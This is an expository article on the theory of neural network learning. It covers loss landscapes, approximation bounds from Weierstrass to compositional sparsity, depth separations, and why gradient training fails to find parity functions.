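# Approximation, compression and the loss landscape in neural network learning

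## What it costs to represent, find and describe a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function reproduces some rule well enough, such as the rule that maps a photograph to the name of the animal in it. The result is an approximate solution, and almost never the only one. Finding it can take an enormous amount of computation, but engineers can often then round its weights coarsely, delete many of them or make small random changes to them, and the network still works nearly as well. Mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists have offered several explanations of why a solution that takes so much computation to find can be stored so compactly, and most of these explanations use the same few concepts.

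### Networks, loss and gradient descent

Neural networks are built from neurons. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed "activation function" to the total. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A shallow network has one such layer between input and output; a deep network has several. Weights and biases are both adjustable, and the word "weights" usually covers both. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at creases, whatever its weights.

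Training requires a loss function, which turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a number, such as the squared difference. The training loss is this number averaged over the training examples, and the population loss is the same number averaged over the whole distribution they came from. The population loss measures how well the network will do on new cases, but nobody can calculate it exactly. A network with a low training loss and a high population loss has memorised its examples.

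Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. It starts from random weights, computes the slope of the loss for each weight (how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased), and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is the step size. The stochastic version, SGD, estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone can write down the network, the data, the loss and the update rule, and record every weight during training. They think training is hard to analyze because of how these parts interact.

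The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all settings of a network's weights. With only two weights, one could draw it as hills and valleys over a plane. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. If the landscape were a single bowl, gradient descent with suitable step sizes would reach the bottom. Petersen and Zech point out that network landscapes are generally not bowl-shaped, so gradient descent may end in a minimum that is not the lowest, or stall at a saddle point, where the surface is level but falls away in some direction.

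All the slopes are zero at a minimum, so telling one minimum from another takes second derivatives. The Hessian is the table of these derivatives, with one entry for each pair of weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss rises steeply along a direction with a large eigenvalue and is flat, at least to second order, along one with a zero eigenvalue. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician told Filan that in an ordinary statistical model with ten parameters, the population loss near its minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, and the minimum is a single point. If only eight squares appear, two parameters are free and the minimum is a plane.

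### One function, many weight settings

Free directions exist because different weight settings can compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the map from each weight setting to the function the network computes. Gradient descent changes the weights, but predictions depend only on the function.

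The smallest useful example is y = a·b·x, two neurons in a row with one weight each and no activation function. The output is linear in the input x but not in the weights a and b. Suppose the target function, which the network should reproduce, is y = x. Every pair with ab = 1 solves the task perfectly, including (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−2, −0.5). If the mean of x² is 1, the population loss under squared error is (ab − 1)², and its minima form the curve ab = 1.

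Along that curve the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction of the curve and 2(a² + b²) in the perpendicular direction. The second eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. ReLU networks can be rescaled in a similar way, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore warn, following earlier work, that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp, and that any claim about flatness depends on the definition used.

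If the target is instead y = 0, the loss is a²b², and its minima form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. Where they cross, changing either a or b alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Every entry of the Hessian is zero there, as it would be on a perfectly flat surface, so curvature alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, analyzes such points by measuring the volume of near-optimal weights around them.

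Functions also occupy very unequal shares of the weight space. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from such inputs to such an output. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the most likely function is some 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least likely one, though most of that range is extrapolated because the sample is too small to show it directly. The functions that appeared often were all simple by a measure based on data compression.

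How much these shares matter depends on the learner. A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that the setting assigned to the observed data. The result is a distribution over all settings, called the posterior. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, so its result depends on the starting point and the route. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not amount to drawing from the posterior. The two can still produce similar functions. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found a strong correlation between the functions that SGD reached and those that the posterior favoured, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

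### Three costs

Sparse parity is a task that clearly distinguishes how hard a solution is to represent, to find and to describe. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether an even or odd number of k particular bits are on. The learner does not know which k bits matter. For example, n could be 50 and k could be 3.

Representing the solution is cheap. Let s be the number of relevant bits that are on, which a neuron can compute by giving weight 1 to the three relevant inputs and 0 to the rest. Then

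1 − 2·ReLU(s) + 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 4·ReLU(s − 2)

equals 1, −1, 1, −1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3. Three neurons suffice, with 157 weights and biases between them, most of them zero. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give k neurons as the minimum for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. This is the representation cost: the parameters that a network needs in order to express the solution at all.

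A solution's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it, which can be far smaller than the number its raw weights occupy. Here, there are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of fifty, so 15 bits are enough to specify the rule to someone who already knows it is a three-bit parity. Writing out the 157 weights as 32-bit numbers would take 5,024 bits.

Finding the solution takes few examples but can take a lot of computation. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so twenty or so will usually leave only the right one. But a guess that contains two of the three relevant bits predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so a learner that works by gradual improvement gets no sign that it is close. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for gradient descent with a constant level of noise, which on any architecture needs a number of steps that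 grows like n raised to a power proportional to k. In their own experiments, with n up to 30 and k up to 4, SGD found the answer within 100,000 steps on a wide range of networks, though in some configurations they counted the task as solved if as few as a fifth of the runs succeeded.

How hard a solution is to find also depends on the method, so "hard to find" always means hard for some class of algorithms. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations, finds the relevant bits quickly. Researchers believe that even slight noise in the labels rules out this fast solution.

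A solution can have a short description and still take a long time to find. Going from k = 3 to k = 6 raises the number of candidates from 19,600 to nearly 16 million, while the description grows only from 15 bits to 24. The length of the description grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, whereas blind search takes time proportional to the number itself. Ordinary networks are more puzzling because their training is not blind. Gradient descent reaches good solutions to tasks far richer than parity, through landscapes with millions or billions of dimensions, and the solutions are still compressible. An explanation has to account for why training needs so many weights and so much computation to reach a solution that takes so much less space to write down, and for which of the many short solutions it can reach.

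In the literature on approximation, "expensive" usually refers to the number of parameters. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* uses the word in this sense and criticizes the classical theorems for not specifying how large a network must be. A result about network size may show that a function needs exponentially many neurons, but it doesn't establish how long training would take to find them. The essay also rightly lists the computation needed to run a network as a separate measure of efficiency, since a network with a short description can still be slow to run. For example, a network that applies the same layer a thousand times only has to store that layer, but computing each answer requires a thousand passes through it.

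### Three sources of error

Learning theory has an older division of the problem, which sorts errors instead of costs. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define its terms for a fixed class of networks, say all those of a given width and depth. Approximation error is the gap in population loss between the best network in the class and the best predictor of any kind. Optimisation error is the gap in training loss between the network that the algorithm delivers and the lowest value in the class. Statistical error, which many authors call estimation or generalisation error, is the largest difference between training loss and population loss for any network in the class. Together they bound how far the trained network falls short of the best possible predictor:

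excess population loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

The factor of two arises because comparing the trained network with the best one in the class takes two steps. The first replaces population loss with training loss for the trained network, and the second replaces training loss with population loss for the best network. Each step adds a term for the difference between the two losses.

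According to *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), a larger class of functions lowers the approximation error but can raise the statistical error, while more data lower the statistical error but increase the computation needed to reach the same optimisation error. Sparse parity is an unusually simple case because three neurons bring the approximation error to zero and a computer can generate as many examples as needed, leaving only the optimisation error.

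In practice, networks typically have more parameters than training examples, and Petersen and Zech note that the classical bounds on statistical error then become void. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them work well on new data, so generalisation depends partly on which one the optimisation algorithm reaches. Simon and colleagues consider it settled that deep networks are expressive enough, but they regard how training picks a good function from so many as an open question.

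Approximation and optimisation also affect each other. Extra width lets a network express more functions, and Petersen and Zech give theoretical arguments that it also connects the valleys of the loss landscape, which makes good minima easier to reach. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that in some cases gradient training of a deep network can succeed only if a simpler class of functions, such as shallow networks, can already approximate the target slightly better than chance.

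Most proofs avoid these entanglements by assuming that training finds the exact minimum, which sets the optimisation error to zero. Jiao and colleagues also review analyses that drop this assumption and control all three errors in a single argument by comparing the trained network with a hand-built one. So far, these analyses require a special architecture of many small networks side by side and a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights within a prescribed region.

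## How many parameters an approximation needs, 1885 to 2017

Three neurons can compute the parity of three bits exactly. For most tasks nobody can write down an exact solution, so mathematicians ask how large a network must be to come within some error ε of the target function. They measure size in neurons or parameters. A network with L layers of W neurons has roughly LW² parameters (Davis and Motamed, 2022, *Approximation Power of Deep Neural Networks*), so doubling the depth doubles the count and doubling the width quadruples it. Approximation theory assumes the target function is fully known and covers only whether good weights exist for a network of a given size.

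### Universal approximation

Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that for any continuous function on a closed interval and any ε > 0, there is a polynomial that stays within ε of the function at every point. In 1989 George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the same for networks with one hidden layer and an S-shaped activation function, provided the layer can be as wide as necessary. The theorem holds for every continuous activation function except polynomials, as Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018) recall in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*. Polynomial activations fail however wide the layer is. With z², for example, the network can only output quadratic functions.

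With ReLUs and a single input, the proof only requires connecting points on the target's graph with straight lines, using one neuron for each change of slope. If the target's slope stays between −1 and 1, points spaced 0.1 apart keep the error below 0.1. If the target oscillates a thousand times over the interval, thousands of points are necessary. The theorem covers both targets, and it does not give a number of neurons because no single number is enough for all continuous functions.

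Almira and colleagues show that the error of shallow networks with at least two inputs can shrink arbitrarily slowly as neurons are added. For any sequence of errors that tends to zero, there is a continuous target for which the best network with n neurons has an error no smaller than the nth term. If the sequence is 1/ln n, getting the error below 0.01 takes more than 10⁴³ neurons. There are equally hard targets for deep ReLU networks. Some specially built activation functions avoid this problem. Guliyev and Ismailov constructed a smooth, S-shaped one with which two neurons can approximate any continuous function of one variable. The exact values of a few weights then have to encode all the detail of the target, which suggests that a count of neurons or parameters can be misleading.

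DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) point out in *Neural Network Approximation* that polynomials, splines (polynomial pieces joined together) and wavelets are also universal, so universality doesn't set networks apart. If networks have an advantage, it must be in how fast the error falls as the number of parameters grows.

### The curse of dimensionality

Joining dots in d dimensions requires a grid, which has 10^d points if there are ten along each axis. Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s. A 28-by-28 greyscale image, the format of a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, so the grid would need 10^784 points.

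If the target is smooth, with s bounded derivatives, a polynomial can follow it closely over a whole patch, so the patches can be about ε^(1/s) wide instead of ε, and about ε^(−d/s) of them are enough. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method whose parameters depend continuously on the target can do better in the worst case. With ε = 0.1 and s = 2, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is 10⁵ parameters for d = 10 and 10³⁹² for d = 784.

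The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology. Suppose the method has n parameters. Divide the input cube into n + 1 cells and put a smooth bump in each. Each cell is about n^(−1/d) wide, so the limit on derivatives keeps each bump's height to at most about n^(−s/d). Let each bump point up or down at any height up to this maximum, with at least one bump at full height. The resulting functions form a surface shaped like an n-dimensional sphere, on which each function f lies opposite −f. By the theorem, any continuous map from such a sphere to lists of n numbers must send some pair of opposite points to the same list. So for some f, the method gives f and −f the same weights and therefore the same network, which must miss one of them by at least the full height of a bump. Setting n^(−s/d) equal to ε gives n = ε^(−d/s).

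In numerical work it is natural to require that the weights depend continuously on the target, so that a tiny change in the target doesn't change them drastically, but a network's weights don't have to. Dmitry Yarotsky showed in 2017 that deep ReLU networks reach the ε^(−d/s) rate up to a logarithmic factor. In later work, partly with Anton Zhevnerchuk, he dropped the continuity requirement and reduced the count to about ε^(−d/(2s)) for very deep networks. In the image example, that is 10¹⁹⁶ parameters instead of 10³⁹². The construction stores the target's values at many grid points in the binary digits of a single weight and uses the extra layers to read the digits out one by one. DeVore and colleagues compare the set of functions that such networks can output to a space-filling surface. The set passes close to more functions than classical methods can reach with the same number of parameters,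 but finding the right parameters becomes numerically unstable.

This reduces the number of parameters but not the total number of bits. Andrey Kolmogorov showed in the 1950s that specifying an arbitrary function of this smoothness to within ε takes about ε^(−d/s) bits, whatever the method. Each of the 10¹⁹⁶ parameters would therefore need about 10¹⁹⁶ bits.

For networks with one hidden layer, dropping the continuity requirement hardly helps. Almira and colleagues build on a theorem by Vitaly Maiorov, which implies that the worst-case error of such a network cannot shrink faster than n^(−s/(d−1)), whatever the weights and activation function. The image example still requires more than 10³⁹¹ neurons.

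### Barron's bound

Andrew Barron's theorem of 1993 seems to escape the curse. Any reasonable function is a combination of waves, and its Fourier transform f̂(ω) gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Barron defined the constant

C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω,

which is large when the target contains strong high-frequency waves. He proved that a shallow network with n S-shaped neurons can bring the root-mean-square error down to about C/√n. An error of ε therefore takes about (C/ε)² neurons, and d does not appear in the formula.

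The proof uses random sampling. Barron wrote the target as an average over infinitely many simple functions, each of which a few neurons can approximate, and then drew n of them at random. The sampling error falls as 1/√n in any dimension, just as an opinion poll's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Barron also showed that for methods that combine a fixed set of n building blocks, the worst-case error on the same functions shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d), which is much slower when the dimension d is large.

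The bound depends on the dimension through C, which has to be finite for the bound to mean anything. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume that the target has slightly more than d/2 derivatives. Barron's version of this assumption requires 394 derivatives for 784 inputs. If s is about d/2, the bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli becomes ε^(−2), which is also Barron's rate, so the two theorems are consistent. Barron's class of functions gets more restrictive as the number of inputs grows.

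Even a finite C can be enormous. Take d inputs that are each 0 or 1, sort them into pairs, and let the target be 1 if an even number of pairs consist of two ones, and −1 otherwise. A pair (u, v) contributes a factor of −1 if both are one and 1 if not. Written in waves, with a = cos πu and b = cos πv, this factor is

½(1 + a + b − ab).

The absolute values of its four coefficients add up to 2. The target is the product of d/2 such factors, so its total is 2^(d/2), and C computed from this formula is larger still. For d = 784, C exceeds 10¹¹⁸, and Barron's bound then exceeds 10²³⁰ neurons. An upper bound that large is useless as a guarantee, though it doesn't prove that a shallow network needs that many neurons. A network with two hidden layers computes this target exactly with 784 neurons. The first layer has 392 neurons that each detect a pair of ones, and the second has 392 that compute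 the parity of the number of pairs detected, in the same way as for sparse parity.

In *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, Hoogland and Furman raise the same objection to Barron's bound, that C grows exponentially with the number of inputs for general classes of targets.

### Why some assumption about the target is unavoidable

No construction could remove the problem for all targets. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s make this precise for learning. Suppose a learner is trying to predict a yes-or-no function of seven bits, which has 128 possible inputs, and has seen the correct answers for 100 of them. On each unseen input, half of the functions that fit these answers give "yes" and half give "no". Averaged over all these functions, every learner therefore gets half of the other 28 inputs right, so a neural network does no better than random guessing.

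A similar counting argument applies to network size. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits, while a network whose weights take up N bits in total has at most 2^N settings, so most of these functions need a network with nearly 2^n bits of weights. For black-and-white images with 784 pixels, this is about 10²³⁶ bits. Efficient approximation is possible only for a tiny minority of functions, so the claim that networks approximate real tasks efficiently implies that those tasks belong to the minority. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show whether they do, because they average over all functions with equal weight, which is a poor model of the tasks people care about. Hoogland and Furman conclude that in practice a learner can do well on the real world by accepting limits on what it can learn.

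One candidate for the required restriction is a lack of fast oscillation. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues documented that networks tend to fit the slow waves in a target before the fast ones, which is called spectral bias. ReLUs are well suited to slow variation. A long, gentle curve takes only a few straight pieces, but a wave that rises and falls 50 times takes about a hundred, and a shallow network needs a neuron for each. If the slow waves in natural data carry most of the meaning and the fast ones are mostly noise, fitting the slow waves first also helps a network ignore the noise.

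But spectral bias depends on details that don't seem to matter much for success. Hoogland and Furman cite two groups that removed the bias and reported better results on some image tasks. Hong and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU with a small triangular "hat" function, and Tancik and colleagues (2020) fed the inputs through sine waves first. The hat function is made of straight pieces, just like the ReLU, so straight pieces alone don't explain the bias. More seriously, shallow networks also have the bias, so it cannot explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones, though it may help explain why networks do well on smooth targets.

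### What depth adds

Matus Telgarsky gave the cleanest demonstration of an advantage for depth in 2015 and 2016. His building block is the tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. If the output of T goes into a second copy of T, the second copy receives every value between 0 and 1 twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. It therefore draws two tents. A third copy draws four. Each copy costs two neurons and doubles the number of straight pieces, so after 20 copies the network has 40 neurons and its graph has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces.

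In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one crease to the graph. A network with m neurons therefore draws at most m + 1 pieces, so the same sawtooth takes more than a million neurons. That is about three million parameters, compared with 121 for the deep network. Approximating the sawtooth is no easier than drawing it exactly, because a graph with far fewer pieces crosses the middle height too few times and is on the wrong side of it for about half of the interval.

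Intermediate depths are possible too, since one can draw several doublings at once in a wider layer:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

The second hidden layer provides most of the saving in this example, and layers after the tenth add none. Telgarsky proved more generally that, for every k, a network with k layers needs about 2^k neurons to approximate certain networks with about k³ layers and a fixed number of neurons per layer.

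The sawtooth is an unusual function to want to approximate, because its slope is about a million everywhere. Moving the input by one millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. If its slope were at most 1, its teeth could be only about a millionth high, and a network that always output zero would already approximate it very well. Hoogland and Furman complain that such constructions use fine oscillation in one or two inputs in place of many inputs. They also cite Hanin and Rolnick (2019), who found that ReLU networks typically have far fewer pieces than the maximum and that training rarely produces functions like the sawtooth, even in networks that can express them.

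Other separations do involve many inputs. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of d inputs that depend only on the distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate these functions with a size polynomial in d, but a network with one hidden layer needs a size exponential in d. With two hidden layers, the first can approximate the squares of the inputs, whose sum is the squared distance, and the second can then apply a function to that sum.

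Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick (2017) studied an even more ordinary task, multiplying n numbers. For a smooth activation function σ with a non-zero second derivative at zero, four neurons approximately multiply two small numbers:

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ″(0)).

Four neurons can approximately multiply two numbers, because σ(z) + σ(−z) equals a constant plus σ″(0)z² plus much smaller terms, and (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Multiplying n numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes n − 1 of these four-neuron gates, or 4(n − 1) neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons. For 32 numbers, the deep network needs 124 neurons and the shallow one needs 4.3 billion. The 2^n lower bound applies when a network of one fixed size must be able to reach any accuracy by adjusting its weights. If the tolerance is fixed, a smaller shallow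 network may be enough.

### Circuits and compositional sparsity

Multiplying in pairs is one case of building a complicated function out of many simple ones with few inputs, as any digital computer does. ReLU networks can do the same. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a single neuron computes AND as ReLU(x + y − 1), and two neurons compute exclusive or as ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). A circuit can therefore be turned into a network with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates, not counting neurons that carry values past intermediate layers. A standard circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers has about 160 gates, whereas a lookup table for the same sums would have 2⁶⁴ rows.

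Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, links computability with approximation by turning programs into circuits. In one step, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) reads one symbol and changes one cell of its memory. Laying out all its steps in sequence gives a circuit in which each gate has at most three inputs. A program that runs for T steps needs about T log T gates. Replacing each gate with a few neurons then gives a network whose size is polynomial in the number of bits of precision. The paper, which lists GPT-5 on its author line, has some minor errors (its formula for NOT gives 0 for every input), but the simulation of programs by circuits is a long-established result.

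Poggio and his collaborators call functions of this kind compositionally sparse. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define them as functions of d inputs that one can build from a number of constituent functions polynomial in d, each of which depends on at most a small constant number of variables. They prove that every function computable in polynomial time has this property. The payoff is in the parameter count. If each of m constituents has k inputs and r bounded derivatives, a deep network that copies their arrangement needs about

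m · ε^(−k/r)

parameters. The exponent now contains k where it used to contain d. For a binary tree over 784 inputs, with 783 constituents of two inputs each and r = 2, an error of 0.1 takes about 8,000 parameters. For an arbitrary function with the same number of inputs and the same smoothness, the figure was 10³⁹².

Compositional sparsity restricts the target function only if its constituents must be both few and smooth, and the definition omits smoothness. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables can be built from additions and about 2d² continuous functions of one variable. Taken literally, the definition therefore includes every continuous function of real inputs, even the hopeless targets that Almira and colleagues constructed. But Kolmogorov's one-variable functions are so rough that approximating them is as hard as approximating the original function.

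The constituents also have to be insensitive to small errors, since an error in one passes through all the later ones. By Poggio's bound, an error of ε in each constituent can grow to L·K^(L−1)·ε over L levels, where K is the largest factor by which a constituent can magnify a change in its inputs. The tree over 784 inputs has ten levels. With K = 2, a final error of 0.1 requires each constituent to be accurate to about 0.00002, which raises the number of parameters from 8,000 to 40 million. With K = 10, the number is about 80 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may partly cancel. Still, the constant in a formula can be very large even when d does not appear in the exponent.

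Poggio's theorem covers networks that receive their inputs as bits, and it does not extend directly to real-number inputs. No ReLU network can extract the bits of a real number exactly, because its output varies continuously with the input, while the bits change abruptly. *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026) separates a "safe" result for inputs on a grid from a "conditional" one for continuous inputs. The text is a draft that Poggio says still contains errors.

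*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent version of the theory and states the smoothness assumption explicitly for each constituent. It also replaces the parameter count with another measure of size, M, because theorems that require fewer parameters than training examples don't apply to most modern networks. M is the product of one factor per layer. Each factor is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights and biases, with 1 added to the sum for every layer but the last. Once the network is wide enough, the bound depends only on M, so adding more neurons doesn't change it.

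For an arbitrary smooth function, the guaranteed error shrinks as M raised to the power −2α/(2 + d(D + 1)), where α measures smoothness and the depth D grows only as the logarithm of d. With 784 inputs and α = 2, the exponent is about −1/4,500. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 then requires M to be about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, or some 10¹⁹⁶ per layer. For the ten-level binary tree with equally smooth constituents, the exponent is −1/40, so M is 10⁴⁰. The network in the proof has 61 layers of weights, so the average factor per layer is only about 4.5. But the size of the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of levels, so for the very deep circuits that come from simulating a computer, the error shrinks extremely slowly as M grows.

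### From the theorems to real data

Hoogland and Furman's 2023 essay fits these results into one argument. Universal approximation holds for networks, polynomials and lookup tables alike, so it cannot explain what is special about networks. Any useful bound has to assume something about the target. Real-world targets are mostly smooth, and one can often compute them piece by piece and step by step. Both features seem to suit networks, but smoothness helps shallow and deep networks equally, so the advantage of depth must come from the step-by-step structure. Hoogland and Furman consider each known depth separation too artificial for us to learn much from it about real tasks, but nearly all of the separations involve a target with modular or sequential parts. They conclude that networks approximate efficiently because the targets are structured, and that one cannot separate what is special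 about networks from what is special about the real world. The essay later became one of the starting points for the hypothesis that deep learning is a search for short programs.

The counting argument proves Hoogland and Furman's claim that efficient approximation needs a special target, but their account of depth is looser. They compare deep and shallow networks to the complexity classes P and NC. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC those that many processors working in parallel can solve very much faster. Depth would then help with tasks that are sequential by nature. But it also helps with multiplying n numbers, which parallel processors can do in only log₂ n rounds. A single hidden layer needs 2^n neurons for this because it has no way to use intermediate results. The comparison also assumes, without proof, that NC and P differ, which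 Telgarsky's theorem does not need. Hoogland and Furman themselves suggest in a footnote that other complexity classes might fit better.

Whether real targets have this structure is harder to establish. Depth separation theorems prove that deep networks need far fewer parameters than shallow ones to approximate certain functions. Theorems on compositional sparsity prove that a small deep network can approximate a target if the target has few, smooth and stable constituents. Neither kind of theorem shows that targets involving photographs or sentences meet these conditions. Hoogland and Furman acknowledge that applying the results to real data rests on "opportunistic assumptions" about the world.

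Danhofer and colleagues try to close the gap with computability. People recognize handwritten digits in a fraction of a second, so some physical process of limited size computes the answer, at least approximately, and any such process should have an equivalent circuit. This makes it very plausible that real tasks belong to the tiny minority of functions that a feasible network can represent. It is much weaker evidence about how small the network can be. "Polynomial" describes how network size grows over a whole family of tasks with more and more inputs, so it sets no limit on the size for a single task with 784 inputs. Even within a family, a size of d¹⁰ is polynomial in the number of inputs d, and for d = 784 it comes to about 10²⁹. The existence of a circuit also doesn't imply that its parts are smooth, or that there is only one way to divide the task into parts, since even the product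 of four numbers can be divided in several ways.

Other structures would also lift the curse. Photographs may fill only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. If that surface has ten dimensions and the target is smooth along it, the exponent contains 10 instead of 784, and the estimate drops from 10³⁹² to about 10⁵ without any hierarchy. Or the target may depend only on a few weighted sums of the inputs, which statisticians call a multi-index model. Danhofer and colleagues reply that real data often deviate from the ideal surface, that its dimension may still be too high to explain the success of networks, and that the map from pixels to positions on the surface may be hard to learn. They accept that a full explanation may need both kinds of structure. If a small network works well on some task, that result alone would therefore not show which structure made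 it possible.

The design of successful networks is some evidence for the compositional view. Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, restrict each neuron to a small patch of the layer below, much as a sparse circuit would. Danhofer and colleagues attribute their success to this restriction rather than to their better-known use of the same weights at every position. The restriction suits images because nearby pixels belong together. For other kinds of data, it's usually unclear which inputs belong together, and the network has to learn this during training. Danhofer and colleagues concede that no theorem guarantees it can, since under standard cryptographic assumptions there are small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

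## Functions that networks can represent but training does not find, 1988 to 2026

A small network for a task is useful only if some algorithm can find its weights in a reasonable time. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest gave reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists even for a network of three neurons. Two neurons output yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, and the third outputs yes only if both of the others do. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of labelled examples is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

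The proof encodes an NP-complete puzzle in the training data. In the puzzle, some people sit on several committees, and the task is to divide the people between two rooms so that no committee is entirely in one room. The network has one input per person. The input with everyone off is labeled yes, each input with only one person on is labeled no, and each input with exactly one committee's members on is labeled yes. To fit these labels, at least one of the two hidden neurons must reject each person, and that neuron determines the person's room. Both neurons accept the all-off input, so a neuron can reject a person only if that person has a negative weight. A neuron that rejected every member of a committee would therefore also reject the whole committee, which is labeled yes. So any weights that fit the data place members of every committee in both rooms, which solves the puzzle. Conversely,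 any solution to the puzzle gives weights that fit the data.

This theorem settled little in practice because it concerns the worst possible data, such as encoded seating puzzles, rather than the data people train networks on. It also fixes the network at three neurons. A network with one hidden neuron for each "yes" example can fit the same data without any search, though it only memorises. An explanation of why training fails on some tasks and works on others has to cover ordinary data and the algorithm people use.

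### Why gradients barely depend on the parity

Parity with random inputs is one such task. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) calculated how much the gradient of the population loss changes from one target to another when the inputs are n random bits and the target is the parity of an unknown subset of them. The subset can be any size, so there are 2^n possible targets.

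The argument is short if each bit is +1 or −1, so that a parity is the product of the relevant bits. Let f(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and g(x) the rate at which f(x) changes with one particular weight. For half the squared error, the slope of the population loss for that weight is

E[f(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term involves the target, and it measures the correlation between h and g. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular axes. There are 2^n of these axes in a space of 2^n dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of g with all the parities add up to E[g²], so on average each one is E[g²]/2^n. Adding this up over all the weights gives

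variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^n,

where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

For n = 30, 2^n is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no longer than G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from B random examples gives an error of about G/√B. The batch therefore needs about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, before the target's effect is detectable. For n = 50, that effect is about as small as the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. Changing the architecture doesn't help, because it affects the bound only through G. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks with 10n hidden ReLUs, more than enough to represent any parity, got worse as n increased, and at around n = 30 they did no better than chance. The difficulty isn't limited to binary inputs. Shamir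 had proved a similar bound in 2016 for smoothly distributed real inputs, where the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum, such as a cosine.

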